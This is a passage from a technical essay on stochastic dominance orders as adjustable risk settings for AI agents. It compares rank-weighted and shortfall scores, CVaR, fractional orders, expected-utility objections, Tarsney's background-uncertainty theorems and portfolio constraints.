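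Gains above the target do not affect the ranking. With a target of 10, the coin gamble and the half chance of 11 tie at every order, even though the second dominates the first at order 1. A sure 10 also ties with a sure 1,000. Setting the target above every possible outcome avoids these ties, but it requires a known ceiling, and a high ceiling weakens the effect of the order.

Another remedy is to include the average again. In 1977, Peter Fishburn proposed a model for choosing investments that weighs expected return against a power of the shortfall below a target. Upside then counts again, but the model requires another number to set the rate of exchange between return and shortfall.

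Rank weighting has none of these problems. Multiplying every outcome by ten multiplies the certainty equivalent by ten, adding 3 to every outcome adds 3 to it, and improving any outcome raises it. Its weak points are that it violates expected utility's independence condition and its relation to the higher orders of dominance.

### Where the two scores disagree

The rank score respects dominance at orders 1 and 2, but not always at order 3. Suppose a coin toss leaves someone with 4 on heads and 3 on tails. They must also add a fair bet to one of the two results, and they can choose which. The bet wins 1 three times in four and loses 3 otherwise.

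- **Gamble A**, with the bet after tails, gives 0 with probability ⅛ and 4 with probability ⅞.
- **Gamble B**, with the bet after heads, gives 1 with probability ⅛, 3 with probability ½ and 5 with probability ⅜.

A and B both have an expected value of 3.5 and a variance of 1.75. B dominates A at order 3, as prudence requires, because it places the bet where the person has more. But the expected minimum of two draws is about 3.06 for A and 2.81 for B, so an agent using the rank score at order 3 would choose A, against third-order dominance. It would not switch to B until order 7.

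Moving from A to B raises the outcome by 1 in the bottom eighth of cases, lowers it by 1 in the next half and raises it by 1 in the top three-eighths. At order 3, the rank weights on these groups are 15/64, 40/64 and 9/64, so the loss in the middle outweighs the two gains combined. The weights depend only on each group's place in the ranking, not on how bad its outcome is.

With a squared shortfall, a one-point change counts for more when the outcome is worse. If the target is 4, raising the bottom eighth from 0 to 1 cuts its squared shortfall from 16 to 9, while lowering the middle half from 4 to 3 adds only 1. Weighted by probability, the first change reduces the expected squared shortfall by 0.875 and the second increases it by 0.5, so B has the lower expected squared shortfall.

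This conflict extends beyond the expected minimum. In *Prudence and higher-order risk attitudes in the rank-dependent utility model*, Wang and Wu (2025) work out exactly how much rank weighting the higher orders allow. Their theorem covers anyone who combines an increasing utility function u with rank weights, for outcomes within a fixed range. Neither the utility function nor the weighting needs to be smooth, or even continuous.

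For any order n from 3 upwards, such a person always respects nth-order dominance in only two cases. Either they judge a gamble purely by its worst outcome, or they maximise

λ × E[u(X)] + (1 − λ) × (u at the worst outcome of X),

where λ is above 0 and at most 1, and u has the shape that order n requires. So all the extra weight must fall on the single worst outcome, with everything else weighted in proportion to its probability. Earlier work by Eeckhoudt and colleagues had considered smooth weights applied directly to outcomes, and had found that only equal weighting, which gives the expected value, respects order 3.

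Wang and Wu prove the restriction with pairs built much like A and B. They attach a bet with frequent small wins and rare large losses to one of two nearby outcomes, and add a separate chance of a much worse outcome. Varying that chance moves the bet along the ranking, which tests the weights at every position.

The theorem uses a version of dominance with additional conditions at the top of the range. This version gives the same rankings as the usual one up to order 3, but ranks fewer pairs from order 4 onward. Anyone who respects the usual version therefore also respects this one, so the restriction on weights still applies to them.

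If outcomes are taken at face value, the theorem allows a simple alternative, which is to value a gamble at a weighted mix of its average and its worst outcome. With weight λ on the average, the coin gamble would be worth 5λ. Like the order, λ is a single number that can be adjusted to move the rule from the average to the worst case, and the mix respects every order of dominance. But λ is not an order, and it gives the worst outcome a fixed weight however improbable that outcome is.

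The rank score has its own dominance relation, inverse stochastic dominance, which integrates the quantile function repeatedly. If X dominates Y at inverse order n, X has the higher expected minimum of n − 1 draws. *Moment inequalities for higher-order (inverse) stochastic dominance* compares the coin gamble with one that gives 4 nine times in ten and 4.1 otherwise. The second gamble dominates at inverse order 3, although its expected value is 4.01 and the coin gamble's is 5. It could not dominate under ordinary stochastic dominance, which at every order requires the dominating gamble to have at least as high an expected value.

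To dominate the coin gamble, a sure amount must be at least 5 at inverse order 2, 2.5 at inverse order 3 and 1.25 at inverse order 4. With ordinary orders, the minimum stays at 5 however high the order goes. Raising the inverse order does exclude the least cautious people, so the inverse order comes closer to measuring caution.

A developer therefore has to choose between two meanings of "order 3". The shortfall score guarantees that the agent will not violate third-order dominance, but it requires a target. Rank weighting needs no target, but the agent may then violate third-order dominance.

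### CVaR and other spectral risk measures

Finance already uses a large family of rank-weighted scores. They usually apply to costs, so high values are bad. Pichler (2024), in *Higher order measures of risk and stochastic dominance*, defines a spectral risk measure as

∫ σ(u) × C(u) du,

where C(u) is the cost a fraction u of the way from cheapest to costliest. The weights σ(u) are never negative, average 1 and never fall as u rises, so a worse outcome never gets less weight than a better one. If outcomes are treated as negative costs, the expected minimum of k draws becomes a spectral risk measure with weights kuᵏ⁻¹.

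The best-known member is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome in a chosen worst fraction of cases. It weights every case in that fraction equally and ignores the rest. People in finance also call it "expected shortfall", but it differs from the average shortfall below a fixed threshold, which defines second-order dominance.

CVaR is also adjustable. Applied to outcomes, it makes the coin gamble worth 5 if the fraction is all cases, 3.75 if it is the worst 80% and 0 if it is the worst half. At the worst half, the half chance of 11 is also worth 0, because improvements outside the chosen fraction don't affect CVaR. The expected minimum of k draws always gives some weight to the better half, so it is still higher for the half chance of 11 than for the coin gamble.

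Wang and Wu's theorem also applies to CVaR. The worst half of cases averages 3 for gamble A and 2.5 for gamble B, so CVaR at that level also ranks A above B, whereas third-order dominance ranks B above A.

A further family keeps the higher powers but lets the gamble determine its own target. Pinelis defines it for a cost C as the smallest value, over all thresholds t, of

t + (E[(C − t)₊ⁿ⁻¹] / p)^(1/(n−1)).

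Here p is a probability level chosen in advance. At order 2, the formula gives CVaR for the worst fraction p. At a higher order n, it respects every order of dominance up to n, unlike CVaR and the rank score. Pinelis describes the adjustable power as an index of sensitivity to risk.

Pichler shows that one gamble dominates another at order n exactly when it does at least as well on the corresponding measure at every level. Fixing one level turns the partial order into a complete ranking.

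The probability level, p, replaces the fixed target as a second setting alongside the order, and it limits how much the order can change a gamble's value. With p at 0.8, the coin gamble is worth 3.75 at order 2, 2.5 at order 3 and about 2.22 at order 4. As the order rises without limit, the value levels off at about 1.79 instead of falling to the worst outcome. With p at 0.5 or less, the value is 0 at every order from 2 upwards. Pinelis also finds that, for several skewed distributions, the measure varies rather little with the power. In this family, p controls much of the risk aversion that the order was supposed to control.

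### Fractional orders

Whole-number orders give a coarse scale. Moving from order 2 to order 3 lowers the coin gamble's certainty equivalent from 5 to 2.93 under the shortfall score with a target of 10, and from 5 to 2.5 under rank weighting. Neither order fits a user who values the coin gamble the same as a sure 4.

Both scores also accept fractional orders. At order 2.5, the certainty equivalents are 3.70 and 3.54, respectively. The user who would settle for 4 corresponds to an order of about 2.36 under the first score and 2.32 under the second. At fractional orders, the rank score can't be interpreted as the minimum of several draws, because order 2.5 would mean 1.5 draws, but its weights can still be used.

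Orders below 2 are risk-seeking. At order 1.5, the coin gamble is worth 7.5 under the first score and 7.07 under the second, both more than its average. A setting meant only for caution should therefore go no lower than 2.

Fractional orders of dominance are less straightforward because they have several definitions. Mao, Wang and Zhao, in *Characterizing Fractional Degree Stochastic Dominance by Invariance Laws*, trace the idea to Fishburn in 1976, who used fractional powers of the shortfall. Müller and colleagues (2017) instead limited how much more a person can value a later unit than an earlier one. At their order 1.5, a later unit can be worth at most twice as much. Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Fractional Degree Stochastic Dominance*, set a lower bound on absolute risk aversion, which allows limited risk-seeking. They interpret the fractional order as a benchmark person, and everyone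 the order covers is at least as risk averse as that person.

The same order can set different thresholds in these versions. At order 1.5, a sure amount must be at least 6.67 to dominate the coin gamble under the rule of Müller and colleagues, but at least about 9.31 under that of Huang and colleagues. The second threshold also depends on the units. If the units are ten times as large, so that the coin gamble pays 0 or 1, the threshold is 0.62, or 6.2 in the old units. So the effect of a given order depends on the units in some versions but not in others.

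Mao and colleagues suggest choosing a version by asking which changes in circumstances should not affect its rankings. The rule of Müller and colleagues is the only one of its type that keeps its dominance rankings both when an independent risk is added to the two gambles and when they are multiplied by an independent risk. Other versions preserve more of the cases where neither gamble dominates, but under only one of the two changes.

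Mao and colleagues compared US value funds with the Dow Jones index from 2014 to 2024. Under every version, a noticeable number of funds that did not dominate the index on their own did so once the investor faced an independent background risk. An agent could therefore be able to rank two options after accounting for its user's other risks, even if it could not rank them on their own.

### Who has proposed adjustable rules

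The closest proposal for choosing an order to suit a decision-maker comes from statistics. In *Distorted stochastic dominance*, Lando and Bertoli-Barsotti (2019) raise each gamble's cumulative probabilities to a power and compare the results by second-order dominance. The power sets the order, which can be any number above 1, and order 2 is ordinary second-order dominance. They suggest matching the order to the decision-maker's risk aversion, which an economic experiment or a survey with hypothetical gambles could measure.

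The motivating example for the scale is a choice between a sure amount and a half chance of slightly more. Almost anyone would take the sure amount, including many people who are not generally risk averse. First-order dominance cannot explain this preference because it does not rank the two options, and second-order dominance explains it only for people who are risk averse. An order between first and second explains it for the others too.

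Their scale also becomes more cautious as the order rises above 2. A sure amount dominates the coin gamble if it is at least 2.93 at order 3, or at least 2.06 at order 4. These thresholds equal the gamble's certainty equivalents under the shortfall score with a target of 10. The relation is still partial, so smaller sure amounts remain unranked against the gamble.

Wang, Zou and Xie (2026), in *Dynamic stochastic multi-attribute group decision-making based on fractional-order stochastic dominance criteria*, also find whole-number orders too coarse. They measure how strongly one option dominates another by comparing both their expected values and the expected minimum of two draws from each. The fractional part of the order sets the weight on each comparison. Their method is for groups of people evaluating projects or suppliers over several periods. The order comes from the dominance relation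 between the options, not from the group's taste for risk, and the measure applies only to pairs in which one option dominates the other.

In machine learning, researchers have mostly used dominance to avoid choosing a risk level. *Stochastically Dominant Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trains agents by trial and error in settings where several actions have the same expected return. They choose among these actions by second-order dominance, which favours the least dispersed returns. The paper presents this rule as an advantage over CVaR because it covers many risk levels at once, with none to tune.

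Stochastic dominance leaves some pairs of options unranked. *Beyond Expectations* (2024) extends it so that a learning system can compare any two options, and applies this extension to supervised learning, reinforcement learning and investment portfolios. In the paper's experiments, the method performs about as well as risk-neutral training and achieves better trade-offs between performance and risk.

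None of these proposals uses the order as an AI agent's risk setting. Fishburn's power, Pinelis's index and the order of Lando and Bertoli-Barsotti are all adjustable, but they were designed for human decision-makers such as investors and statisticians. The machine-learning methods, which are for artificial agents, either fix the order or use dominance for another purpose. Using the order as an agent's risk setting would combine the two lines of work, but nobody has yet shown that users can choose an order sensibly or that an agent will follow it.

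## The case against: expected utility, or first-order dominance alone

Two rival views hold that an agent doesn't need the adjustable caution that an order-based score provides. Defenders of expected utility say that an attitude to risk belongs in the utility function, where it cannot make the agent's choices inconsistent. The philosopher Christian Tarsney says that rationality requires nothing beyond first-order dominance, which in most everyday choices favours the option with the higher average.

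### The independence axiom

The case for expected utility starts from four conditions on an agent's preferences: the agent ranks every pair of gambles; if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z; its preferences don't jump as probabilities change; and it meets the independence axiom. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that any agent meeting these conditions acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function.

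The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) states independence as a condition on any gambles X, Y and Z and any probability p above 0. The agent must prefer X to Y exactly when it prefers "X with probability p, otherwise Z" to "Y with probability p, otherwise Z". The reasoning is that if the agent gets Z, the choice between X and Y made no difference, and if it doesn't, it faces the original choice between X and Y.

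Rank weighting violates this axiom. At order 3, the rank score is the expected minimum of two draws. The table shows this score for a sure 3 and the coin gamble, first alone and then each mixed into a larger gamble.

| | Sure 3 | Coin gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 3 | 2.5 |
| With probability 10%, otherwise 10 | 8.67 | 9.025 |
| With probability 10%, otherwise 0 | 0.03 | 0.025 |

In the second row, the mixture containing the sure 3 gives 10 on both draws with probability 0.9², or 81%, and its minimum is 3 the rest of the time. Its expected minimum is therefore 8.1 + 0.57 = 8.67. The mixture containing the coin gamble gives 10 with probability 95% on each draw, so both draws give 10 with probability 90.25%. The agent prefers the sure 3 to the coin gamble on its own, but prefers the coin gamble when each is mixed with a 90% chance of 10.

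The reversal occurs because an outcome's weight depends on its rank. In the plain choice, the bad half of the coin gamble gets weight ¾ and the good half ¼, so losing 3 outweighs gaining 7. In the mixture, both halves fall in the bottom tenth of cases, where the weights are nearly equal (0.0975 and 0.0925), so the agent is close to risk neutral about the gamble. Mixing with a 90% chance of 0 happens to cause no reversal, because it shrinks both scores by the same factor.

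The rank score can't be changed to satisfy independence while remaining cautious unless it loses at least one of two attractive properties. If all outcomes rise by the same amount, its certainty equivalent rises by that amount, and if they all grow by the same factor, it grows by that factor. Among expected-utility rules, only those with exponential or linear utility functions have the first property, and the exponential ones lack the second because z depends on the units. Only the linear rules, which are risk-neutral, have both. Any cautious score with both properties, including CVaR, therefore violates independence.

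### A losing sequence

An agent that violates independence can change its mind partway through a series of choices and lose money as a result. Suppose an agent using the rank score at order 3 will receive 10 with probability 90% and 3 otherwise. Before the outcome is settled, a trader offers to replace the 3 with the coin gamble for a fee of 0.1. The agent pays, because its score rises from 8.67 to 8.925. If the agent then doesn't get the 10, the trader offers to turn the coin gamble back into a sure 3 for another 0.1. The agent pays again, because this leaves it with a sure 2.8 after both fees, and it now scores keeping the gamble at 2.4.

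The agent ends with 9.9 or 2.8, but it would have had 10 or 3 if it had refused both offers, so it is worse off whatever happens. An expected-utility agent would never accept both trades, since it ranks the sure 3 and the coin gamble the same way before and after. Peter Hammond gave a general version of this argument in 1988. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, agents who don't maximise expected utility will be either inconsistent over time or non-consequentialist, meaning that something other than the outcomes still available affects their choices.

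The best-known philosophical defence of such agents is Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, published in 2013. The theory ranks outcomes from worst to best and weights each step up by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. If the function squares the chance and utility equals the outcome, the result is the expected minimum of two draws. Buchak argues that people may reasonably care about features of a whole gamble, such as how bad its worst case is or how spread out its outcomes are. No single outcome has these features, so a utility function of outcomes cannot express them. On this view, the 90% chance of 10 matters to the choice because it turns a 50% chance of getting nothing into a 5% chance.

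Defenders have several replies to the trader. One is that a sensible agent looks ahead and refuses the first offer, because it knows it would later buy back the sure 3 and the first fee would gain it nothing. Looking ahead prevents the loss, but it also means the agent would pay up to 0.255, on top of the trader's first fee, for a device that forced it to keep the coin gamble later. An expected-utility agent would have no reason to pay to lose an option here.

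An agent could instead stick to its original plan, keeping the coin gamble it bought and never paying the second fee. But it would then be holding a gamble that it scores below the sure 3 on offer. This makes the agent harder to inspect, because a checker would need to know what it had planned and which risks it had already survived, as well as the order and the probability estimates.

Other defenders accept the inconsistency and deny that it is irrational. This is harder to defend in software that other people rely on, especially if someone could exploit the inconsistency repeatedly. But a developer can build in either of the first two remedies. The sequence argument therefore shows that rank weighting needs a policy for planning over a whole task, but not that it is always unsafe.

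### The shortfall score escapes

The charge doesn't apply to shortfalls below a fixed target, because minimising them is a way of maximising expected utility. With a target of 10 at order 3, the sure 3 has a squared shortfall of 49 and the coin gamble an average of 50, so the agent takes the sure 3. Mixing each option with a 90% chance of 10 cuts these figures to 4.9 and 5, so the ranking stays the same.

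The target has to stay fixed, though. Suppose a developer sets it at the best available outcome so that the score counts all possible gains. If the agent then mixes each option with a 90% chance of 20, the target moves to 20. The shared 90% adds no shortfall, so the averages become 28.9 for the sure 3 and 25 for the coin gamble, and the ranking reverses. A target that changes with the options therefore brings back the problem the shortfall score had avoided.

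Defenders of expected utility can still ask why anyone should adopt this particular curve, which is flat above the target and makes the agent more risk averse as it nears the target. Their own theory doesn't supply a better one. The standard axioms rule out some ways of being cautious, but they don't determine how cautious to be. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, points out that they allow any increasing function of lives saved. They therefore don't require anyone to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 people to a 51% chance of saving 10.

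### Repeating the gamble

Another argument is that caution on single choices is a mistake because choices add up. Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* begins with ten hikers caught in an avalanche. One rescue plan has a 50% chance of saving all ten and otherwise saves nobody, while the other is certain to save four. This is the coin gamble against a sure 4, and many people would choose the certain plan. But nearly everyone would choose the risky plan as a policy for a large number of similar rescues.

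Over 1,000 independent coin gambles, the total has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of √1,000 × 5, or about 158. An agent that takes a sure 4 each time ends with 4,000. The gambles had about a one in ten billion chance of leaving it with less, and the agent gives up an average of 1,000 to avoid that chance.

Cautious scores agree that this is a bad trade once the agent applies them to the total. The table uses the rank score.

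| Order | One coin gamble | 1,000 independent coin gambles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | About 4,911 |
| 11 | 0.01 | About 4,757 |
| 101 | Below 0.001 | About 4,604 |

At all three orders, the agent prefers a sure 4 to one coin gamble, but prefers 1,000 coin gambles to a sure 4,000. If it applies the rule separately to each of 1,000 choices, it ends up with the sure 4,000, which it ranks below the 1,000 gambles.

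Exponential utility is an exception. With z = 0.1, the coin gamble is worth 3.80 to the agent, and 1,000 independent gambles are worth 1,000 times as much, about 3,799, so the agent refuses a single gamble and also refuses all 1,000 together. Zhao exempts people who are extraordinarily risk averse, and this agent arguably qualifies, because it would accept about 7 in place of a 50% chance of 1,000.

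*Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* proves that expected value is the only score that adds up across independent gambles, respects first-order dominance, values a sure 1 at 1 and gives a finite value to every gamble with finite moments. Exponential utility fails the last condition because it values some of these gambles at minus infinity.

The step from the series back to a single choice is the weak point of the argument. Zhao concedes that the simple version fails. Many decisions will never recur, such as when a game-show contestant playing for charity must choose between keeping $50,000 and a 10% chance of $1 million. Even over a long series, a good total is never certain. If 1,000 people have a disease, and the choice is between a 50% chance of curing them all and a certainty of curing 400, the risky option still has about a 1.8% chance of curing fewer people in total over 100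 repetitions. (Zhao's figure of 2.8% includes ties.) Telling risk-averse people that this chance is small begs the question, because they give bad outcomes extra weight.

Zhao's repair replaces identical repetitions with a long series of different decisions, made by one person over a lifetime or by many people together. Every decision belongs to such a series. All but the most risk-averse people would prefer the whole series to follow expected value, and Zhao argues that this preference should guide each choice in it. Someone who thinks each decision should be judged on its own can still reject that last step.

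One company's AI agents may actually make the same kind of choice thousands of times a day. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, argues that anyone who controls many agents should consider their combined results and therefore make each agent risk neutral, because the total will almost certainly be better. Thoma (2021), in *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf*, adds that considering agents together accounts for how they affect one another. A designer of self-driving cars can then ask which driving styles are safest for everyone together, instead of treating the other cars' behaviour as given.

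### When copies err together

"Almost certainly" depends on the gambles being independent, but copies of one AI model share their training and therefore many of their mistakes. Suppose all 1,000 coin gambles depend on the same fact, which every copy judges the same way. The total is then 0 or 10,000 with equal probability. The mean is still 5,000, but the standard deviation rises from 158 to 5,000. This is the original coin gamble with the stakes multiplied by 1,000, and its rank score at order 3 is 2,500, well below a sure 4,000.

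A much weaker link between the gambles also makes a low total far more likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared flaw makes all the gambles succeed or fail together, and that they are otherwise independent. The chance of ending with less than 4,000 rises from one in ten billion to about one in twenty, and in nearly all of those cases the total is 0. At order 3, the agent would still choose the gambles, which are now worth about 4,450. It would switch to the sure amounts if the chance of a shared flaw exceeded about 21%.

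The copies can also err together by sharing a miscalibrated estimate. If they all think the gamble succeeds half of the time and the true rate is 35%, the total averages 3,500 and they almost certainly do worse than 4,000. Repeating the gamble then makes the loss more certain. So the argument is a good reason to apply a cautious rule to totals rather than to single choices, but those totals have to account for the chance that all the copies are wrong.

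### Requiring only first-order dominance

In Tarsney's theory, an option is rationally permissible if and only if no other available option dominates it at first order. Almost nobody disputes that people should reject dominated options, and Buchak's theory and expected utility both require this too. The controversial claim is that rationality requires nothing more.

When gambles are considered in isolation, the theory seems far too permissive. It allows an agent to choose either a sure 4 or the coin gamble, and even to save 10 people with probability 51% rather than 1,000 with probability 50%. Tarsney replies that nobody faces such gambles in isolation. The overall payoff is what the option yields plus a background payoff that doesn't depend on the choice. For example, someone choosing a pension fund cares about their total wealth at retirement, most of which comes from elsewhere. Someone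 who cares about the total value in the world is extremely unsure how much there is already.

Tarsney illustrates the effect with Methuselah, the only conscious being in the universe. He can have 100 more years of happy life for certain, or a 10% chance of 1,500 years and otherwise none. Either choice seems reasonable if nothing else is at stake. But if a box will also give him a random number of further years, happy or unhappy, which could easily be in the thousands, the sure option no longer guarantees him 100 happy years. The risky option then gives him a better chance of reaching any given total, so it dominates.

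For example, suppose a gamble is equally likely to save two lives or cause one death, and the alternative is to do nothing. For any threshold, the gamble raises the total payoff above it if the gamble succeeds and the background payoff was less than 2 below the threshold. It lowers the total below the threshold if it fails and the background payoff was less than 1 above. The first range is twice as wide as the second, so the gamble dominates if the probability density of the background payoff never changes by more than a factor of 2 over a distance of 3.

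This requires what Tarsney calls large tails, meaning that the density never falls faster than some fixed percentage rate. A normal distribution doesn't qualify, because its density falls at an ever higher percentage rate away from the centre. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* separately proves that for any two gambles with different finite means, some independent noise makes the one with the higher mean dominate at first order, and that the noise needs thick tails.

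The noise needed can be modest. For an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10, background noise with a standard deviation of $3,525 is enough to make accepting dominate refusing, and 99% of that noise can come from a normal distribution. The same source proves a second-order version for gambles with equal means, in which the gamble with the lower variance comes to dominate.

Both tails of the background matter when the choice is between two gambles. *Background risk and small-stakes risk aversion* (2020) shows that if the background is known only to have a heavy left tail, a higher mean no longer guarantees dominance. A sure 6 has a higher mean than the coin gamble, but if the background's right tail is thin, the gamble's 10 makes very high totals more likely than the sure 6 does, so the sure 6 doesn't dominate.

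### The two theorems

Tarsney's two theorems state how much background uncertainty is enough for option X to first-order dominate option Y, and when no prize is large enough for it to do so. Δ(x) is the chance that X yields at least x minus the chance that Y does. Δ⁺ is the size of Δ where it is positive, Δ⁻ is its size where it is negative, and β is the density of the background.

The Upper Bound Theorem gives a sufficient condition. X dominates Y, with the background included, if

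∫ Δ⁺(x) dx / ∫ Δ⁻(x) dx > r,

where r is the largest ratio between the values of β at two points no further apart than the range over which X and Y differ. The left side compares X's upside with its downside, and it exceeds 1 whenever X has the higher expected value. Stretching a large-tailed background brings r down towards 1. The more uncertain the background, the closer dominance comes to ranking options by expected value.

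For the coin gamble against a sure 4, the upside is 3 and the downside is 2, so the ratio of upside to downside is 1.5. Suppose the background has a Laplace distribution, which peaks at the center and falls off exponentially on both sides at a rate set by a scale parameter. The theorem guarantees that the coin gamble dominates if the scale is above about 24.7. A direct calculation shows that a scale of about 12.2 is enough, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

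The Lower Bound Theorem gives a necessary condition. X can dominate Y only if

max Δ(x) > max ∫ Δ⁻(x − y) β(y) dy,

where both maximums are over all x. The left side is the most that X could add to the chance of reaching any total. The right side is the most that its downside takes away. If X's advantage rests on a very small probability, the left side is very small too, however large the prize.

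Tarsney works through both situations with the same background, a Laplace distribution with a scale of about 167 and a 95% chance of lying between −500 and 500 lives. The first gamble causes one death with probability 50%, saves two people with probability p and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is positive if p is above 0.25. In the left tail, where the test is hardest, the density changes by about 0.6% per life. The background is therefore about 0.5045 times as likely to lie within 1 life above a threshold as within 2 lives below it. The gamble dominates doing nothing if p exceeds half that ratio, or 0.25226, which is only slightly above the 0.25 needed for a positive expected value.

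The second gamble saves 2,000 people instead of two. Its expected value is positive if p is above 0.00025, but it dominates only if p is above about 0.0030, twelve times as high. A prize of 2,000 already lifts almost any background in the left tail over a threshold just above it, so a larger prize barely helps, and even an infinite one would need a probability of about 0.0030. A Cauchy distribution with the same 95% range has much heavier tails and raises the probability required for dominance to about 0.260 for the first gamble and 0.0095 for the second.

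The same reasoning applies to a choice between saving one life for certain and a tiny chance of enabling an astronomically large future. Tarsney suggests that the middle half of a reasonable person's uncertainty about the value in the universe spans at least a billion lives. The probability that this background value falls within any one-life interval is then around one in a billion, and a long shot less likely than that cannot dominate saving the one life. If the long shot has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ and would produce 10⁵² lives, its expected gain is 10²² lives, but the agent may still save the one life.

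### What is left for the order to set

If an agent includes its background uncertainty, raising the order often changes nothing. Both scores respect first-order dominance, so once the coin gamble dominates a sure 4, the agent takes the gamble at order 3 and at order 101. Without any background, first-order dominance doesn't rank the gamble against any sure amount between 0 and 10. With Tarsney's background, the gamble dominates every sure amount below about 4.93, and every sure amount above about 5.07 dominates the gamble. The order can therefore affect the choice only when the sure amount falls between those two values, a gap of about 0.15.

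First-order dominance again leaves many choices unranked when the stakes are large compared with the background uncertainty. If the gamble pays 0 or 10,000 and the background stays the same, first-order dominance does not rank the gamble against sure amounts between about 116 and 9,884. An agent managing a person's life savings would therefore need a risk setting, though one making small purchases for a wealthy user might have little use for it. Tarsney's rule also permits an agent either to accept or to turn down a long shot, so a developer who wants predictable behaviour still needs a way to choose among the undominated options. An order-based score could provide one.

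Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, finds it absurd to leave two options unranked whenever neither dominates the other, and would use dominance only as a backup for cases in which expected values fail. One such case is the St. Petersburg game, which pays 2 with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛ and so on, so its expected value is infinite. Adding 1 to every prize leaves the expected value infinite, so comparing expected values cannot detect the improvement, but first-order dominance can. Under this proposal, expected value would still decide ordinary choices, including those that rest on a tiny chance of an enormous finite prize.

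### Is the background independent?

Besides the assumptions about the background's tails and width, Tarsney defines the background as independent of both the choice and the result of the chosen option. Without independence, the dominance can disappear. Suppose the coin gamble pays 10 when the background is above its midpoint and 0 when it is below. The gamble still averages 5. But however wide the background is, a sure 4 gives a better chance of reaching any threshold below the midpoint, because the gamble pays nothing when the background alone falls short of that threshold.

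The opposite link also prevents dominance. If the gamble pays 10 only when the background is below its midpoint, it works like insurance. The total is then more likely to reach any threshold more than 10 above the midpoint with a sure 4 than with the gamble.

When the dependence is weaker, the coin gamble can still dominate a sure 4. It does if the background is very wide and the chance of success varies slowly across it, staying safely above 40% at every level. The threshold is 40% because the gamble then averages exactly 4. An agent that succeeds half the time overall, but only 35% of the time when everything else is going badly, has no dominance argument for taking the gamble.

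Such links are easy to find. Someone who doesn't know whether insects have experiences also doesn't know how much suffering the world already contains or how much good a project to help insects would do. For one copy of an AI agent, the background includes the results of all the other copies' choices, and a flaw they all share would make that background worse in the same cases where its own gamble fails.

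## What caution costs in expected value

An agent that takes a sure 4 instead of the coin gamble gives up 1 in expected value to avoid the risk of getting 0. If a dominance relation covers all thresholds, no order ranks a gamble above one with a higher average, so the relation can't rank the sure 4 above the coin gamble. If the thresholds stop at an upper limit, orders 3 and above can rank the option with the lower average first. How much expected value the agent will give up for safety then depends on both the limit and the order.

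### The average comes first

The shortest proof uses the risk-neutral person, who belongs to the group for every order. If X dominates Y, this person must find X at least as good as Y, so X's expected value is at least as high as Y's.

The shortfall moments lead to the same result and show where a gamble with a lower average fails. Take a threshold t above every possible outcome, and write k for n − 1. The shortfall is then simply t − X, and

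E[(t − X)ᵏ] = tᵏ − k tᵏ⁻¹ E[X] + terms in tᵏ⁻² and lower powers.

The first term is the same for both gambles. As t grows, the second term outweighs the later terms, so the gamble with the higher expected value eventually has the smaller shortfall moment. A gamble with a lower expected value therefore fails at some high threshold, however well it does at low ones.

At order 3, the average squared shortfall from a threshold t above 10 is t² − 8t + 16 for the sure 4 and t² − 10t + 50 for the coin gamble. The gamble's is larger by 34 − 2t, which turns negative above 17. The sure 4 has the smaller squared shortfall at every threshold between 0 and 17, so it fails to dominate only because of thresholds above 17, which are higher than any outcome either option can produce.

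If one gamble dominates another and their means are equal, the dominating gamble cannot have a higher variance. If the variances are also equal, it cannot have a lower third moment, and so on through the higher moments, with the direction alternating. Peter Fishburn proved this in 1980 for outcomes that are never negative, and G. L. O'Brien extended it to all outcomes in 1984. *Moment inequalities for higher-order (inverse) stochastic dominance* restates the theorem and proves a partial converse. If gambles X and Y share their first n − 1 moments and the nth favours X, there is an independent background risk that makes X dominate Y at order n.

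Rank weighting does not give the average this priority. If two gambles have the same expected minimum of two draws and one dominates the other at inverse order 3, the paper's theorem for inverse dominance implies that the dominating gamble cannot have the higher average. A sure 2.5 dominates the coin gamble in this way, and choosing it gives up half the expected value.

### A higher order is a looser constraint

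Investors sometimes look for the highest expected return among portfolios that dominate a benchmark. A portfolio that dominates the benchmark at one order also does so at every higher order, so raising the order never excludes a portfolio that already qualified and may admit others.

Lakshmanan, Pichler and Kopa (2025), in *Higher-Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints in Optimization*, measured how dominance constraints affect average return, using 22 years of annual returns for eight assets. Their benchmark was an equal split, which averaged 10.65% a year. Among portfolios that dominated it, the highest average was 11.00% at order 2 and 11.03% at order 3. The best single asset averaged 14.12%, so the second-order constraint lowered the highest achievable average by about 3.1 percentage points, and moving to the third order raised it by 0.03 points.

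On 22 days of returns for five other assets, the best average daily return rose from about 0.30% at order 2 to about 0.35% at infinite order. The portfolio also became less diversified, until nearly all of it was in the asset with the highest average return. Lakshmanan and colleagues define infinite order as comparing only the worst outcomes, so a portfolio qualifies if its worst day is no worse than the benchmark's. This differs from the definition based on exponential utilities.

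The paper concludes that higher orders of stochastic dominance lead to better returns, but its figures don't show that they would earn more in future. A higher order loosens the constraint, which can never lower the best attainable average, and the paper measures returns on the same data it uses to choose the portfolios.

A developer who uses the order as a safety setting might let an agent depart from a safe default only when its plan dominates the default at order n. Raising n then gives the agent more freedom, the opposite of its effect in an order-based score.

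### Stopping the thresholds

In 1976, Fishburn studied a version of dominance that compares shortfall moments only at thresholds within a fixed interval. Light and Perlroth call it bounded stochastic dominance. With an interval from 0 to 10, the sure 4 dominates the coin gamble at order 3.

| Threshold t | Average squared shortfall, coin gamble | Average squared shortfall, sure 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
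| 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 6 | 18 | 4 |
| 8 | 32 | 16 |
| 10 | 50 | 36 |
| 14 | 106 | 100 |
| 17 | 169 | 169 |
| 20 | 250 | 256 |

The ranking still holds if the upper limit rises to 17, but fails if it goes any higher. At order 2, the ranking already fails at a limit of 10, because the sure 4's average shortfall from 10 is 6, while the coin gamble's is 5.

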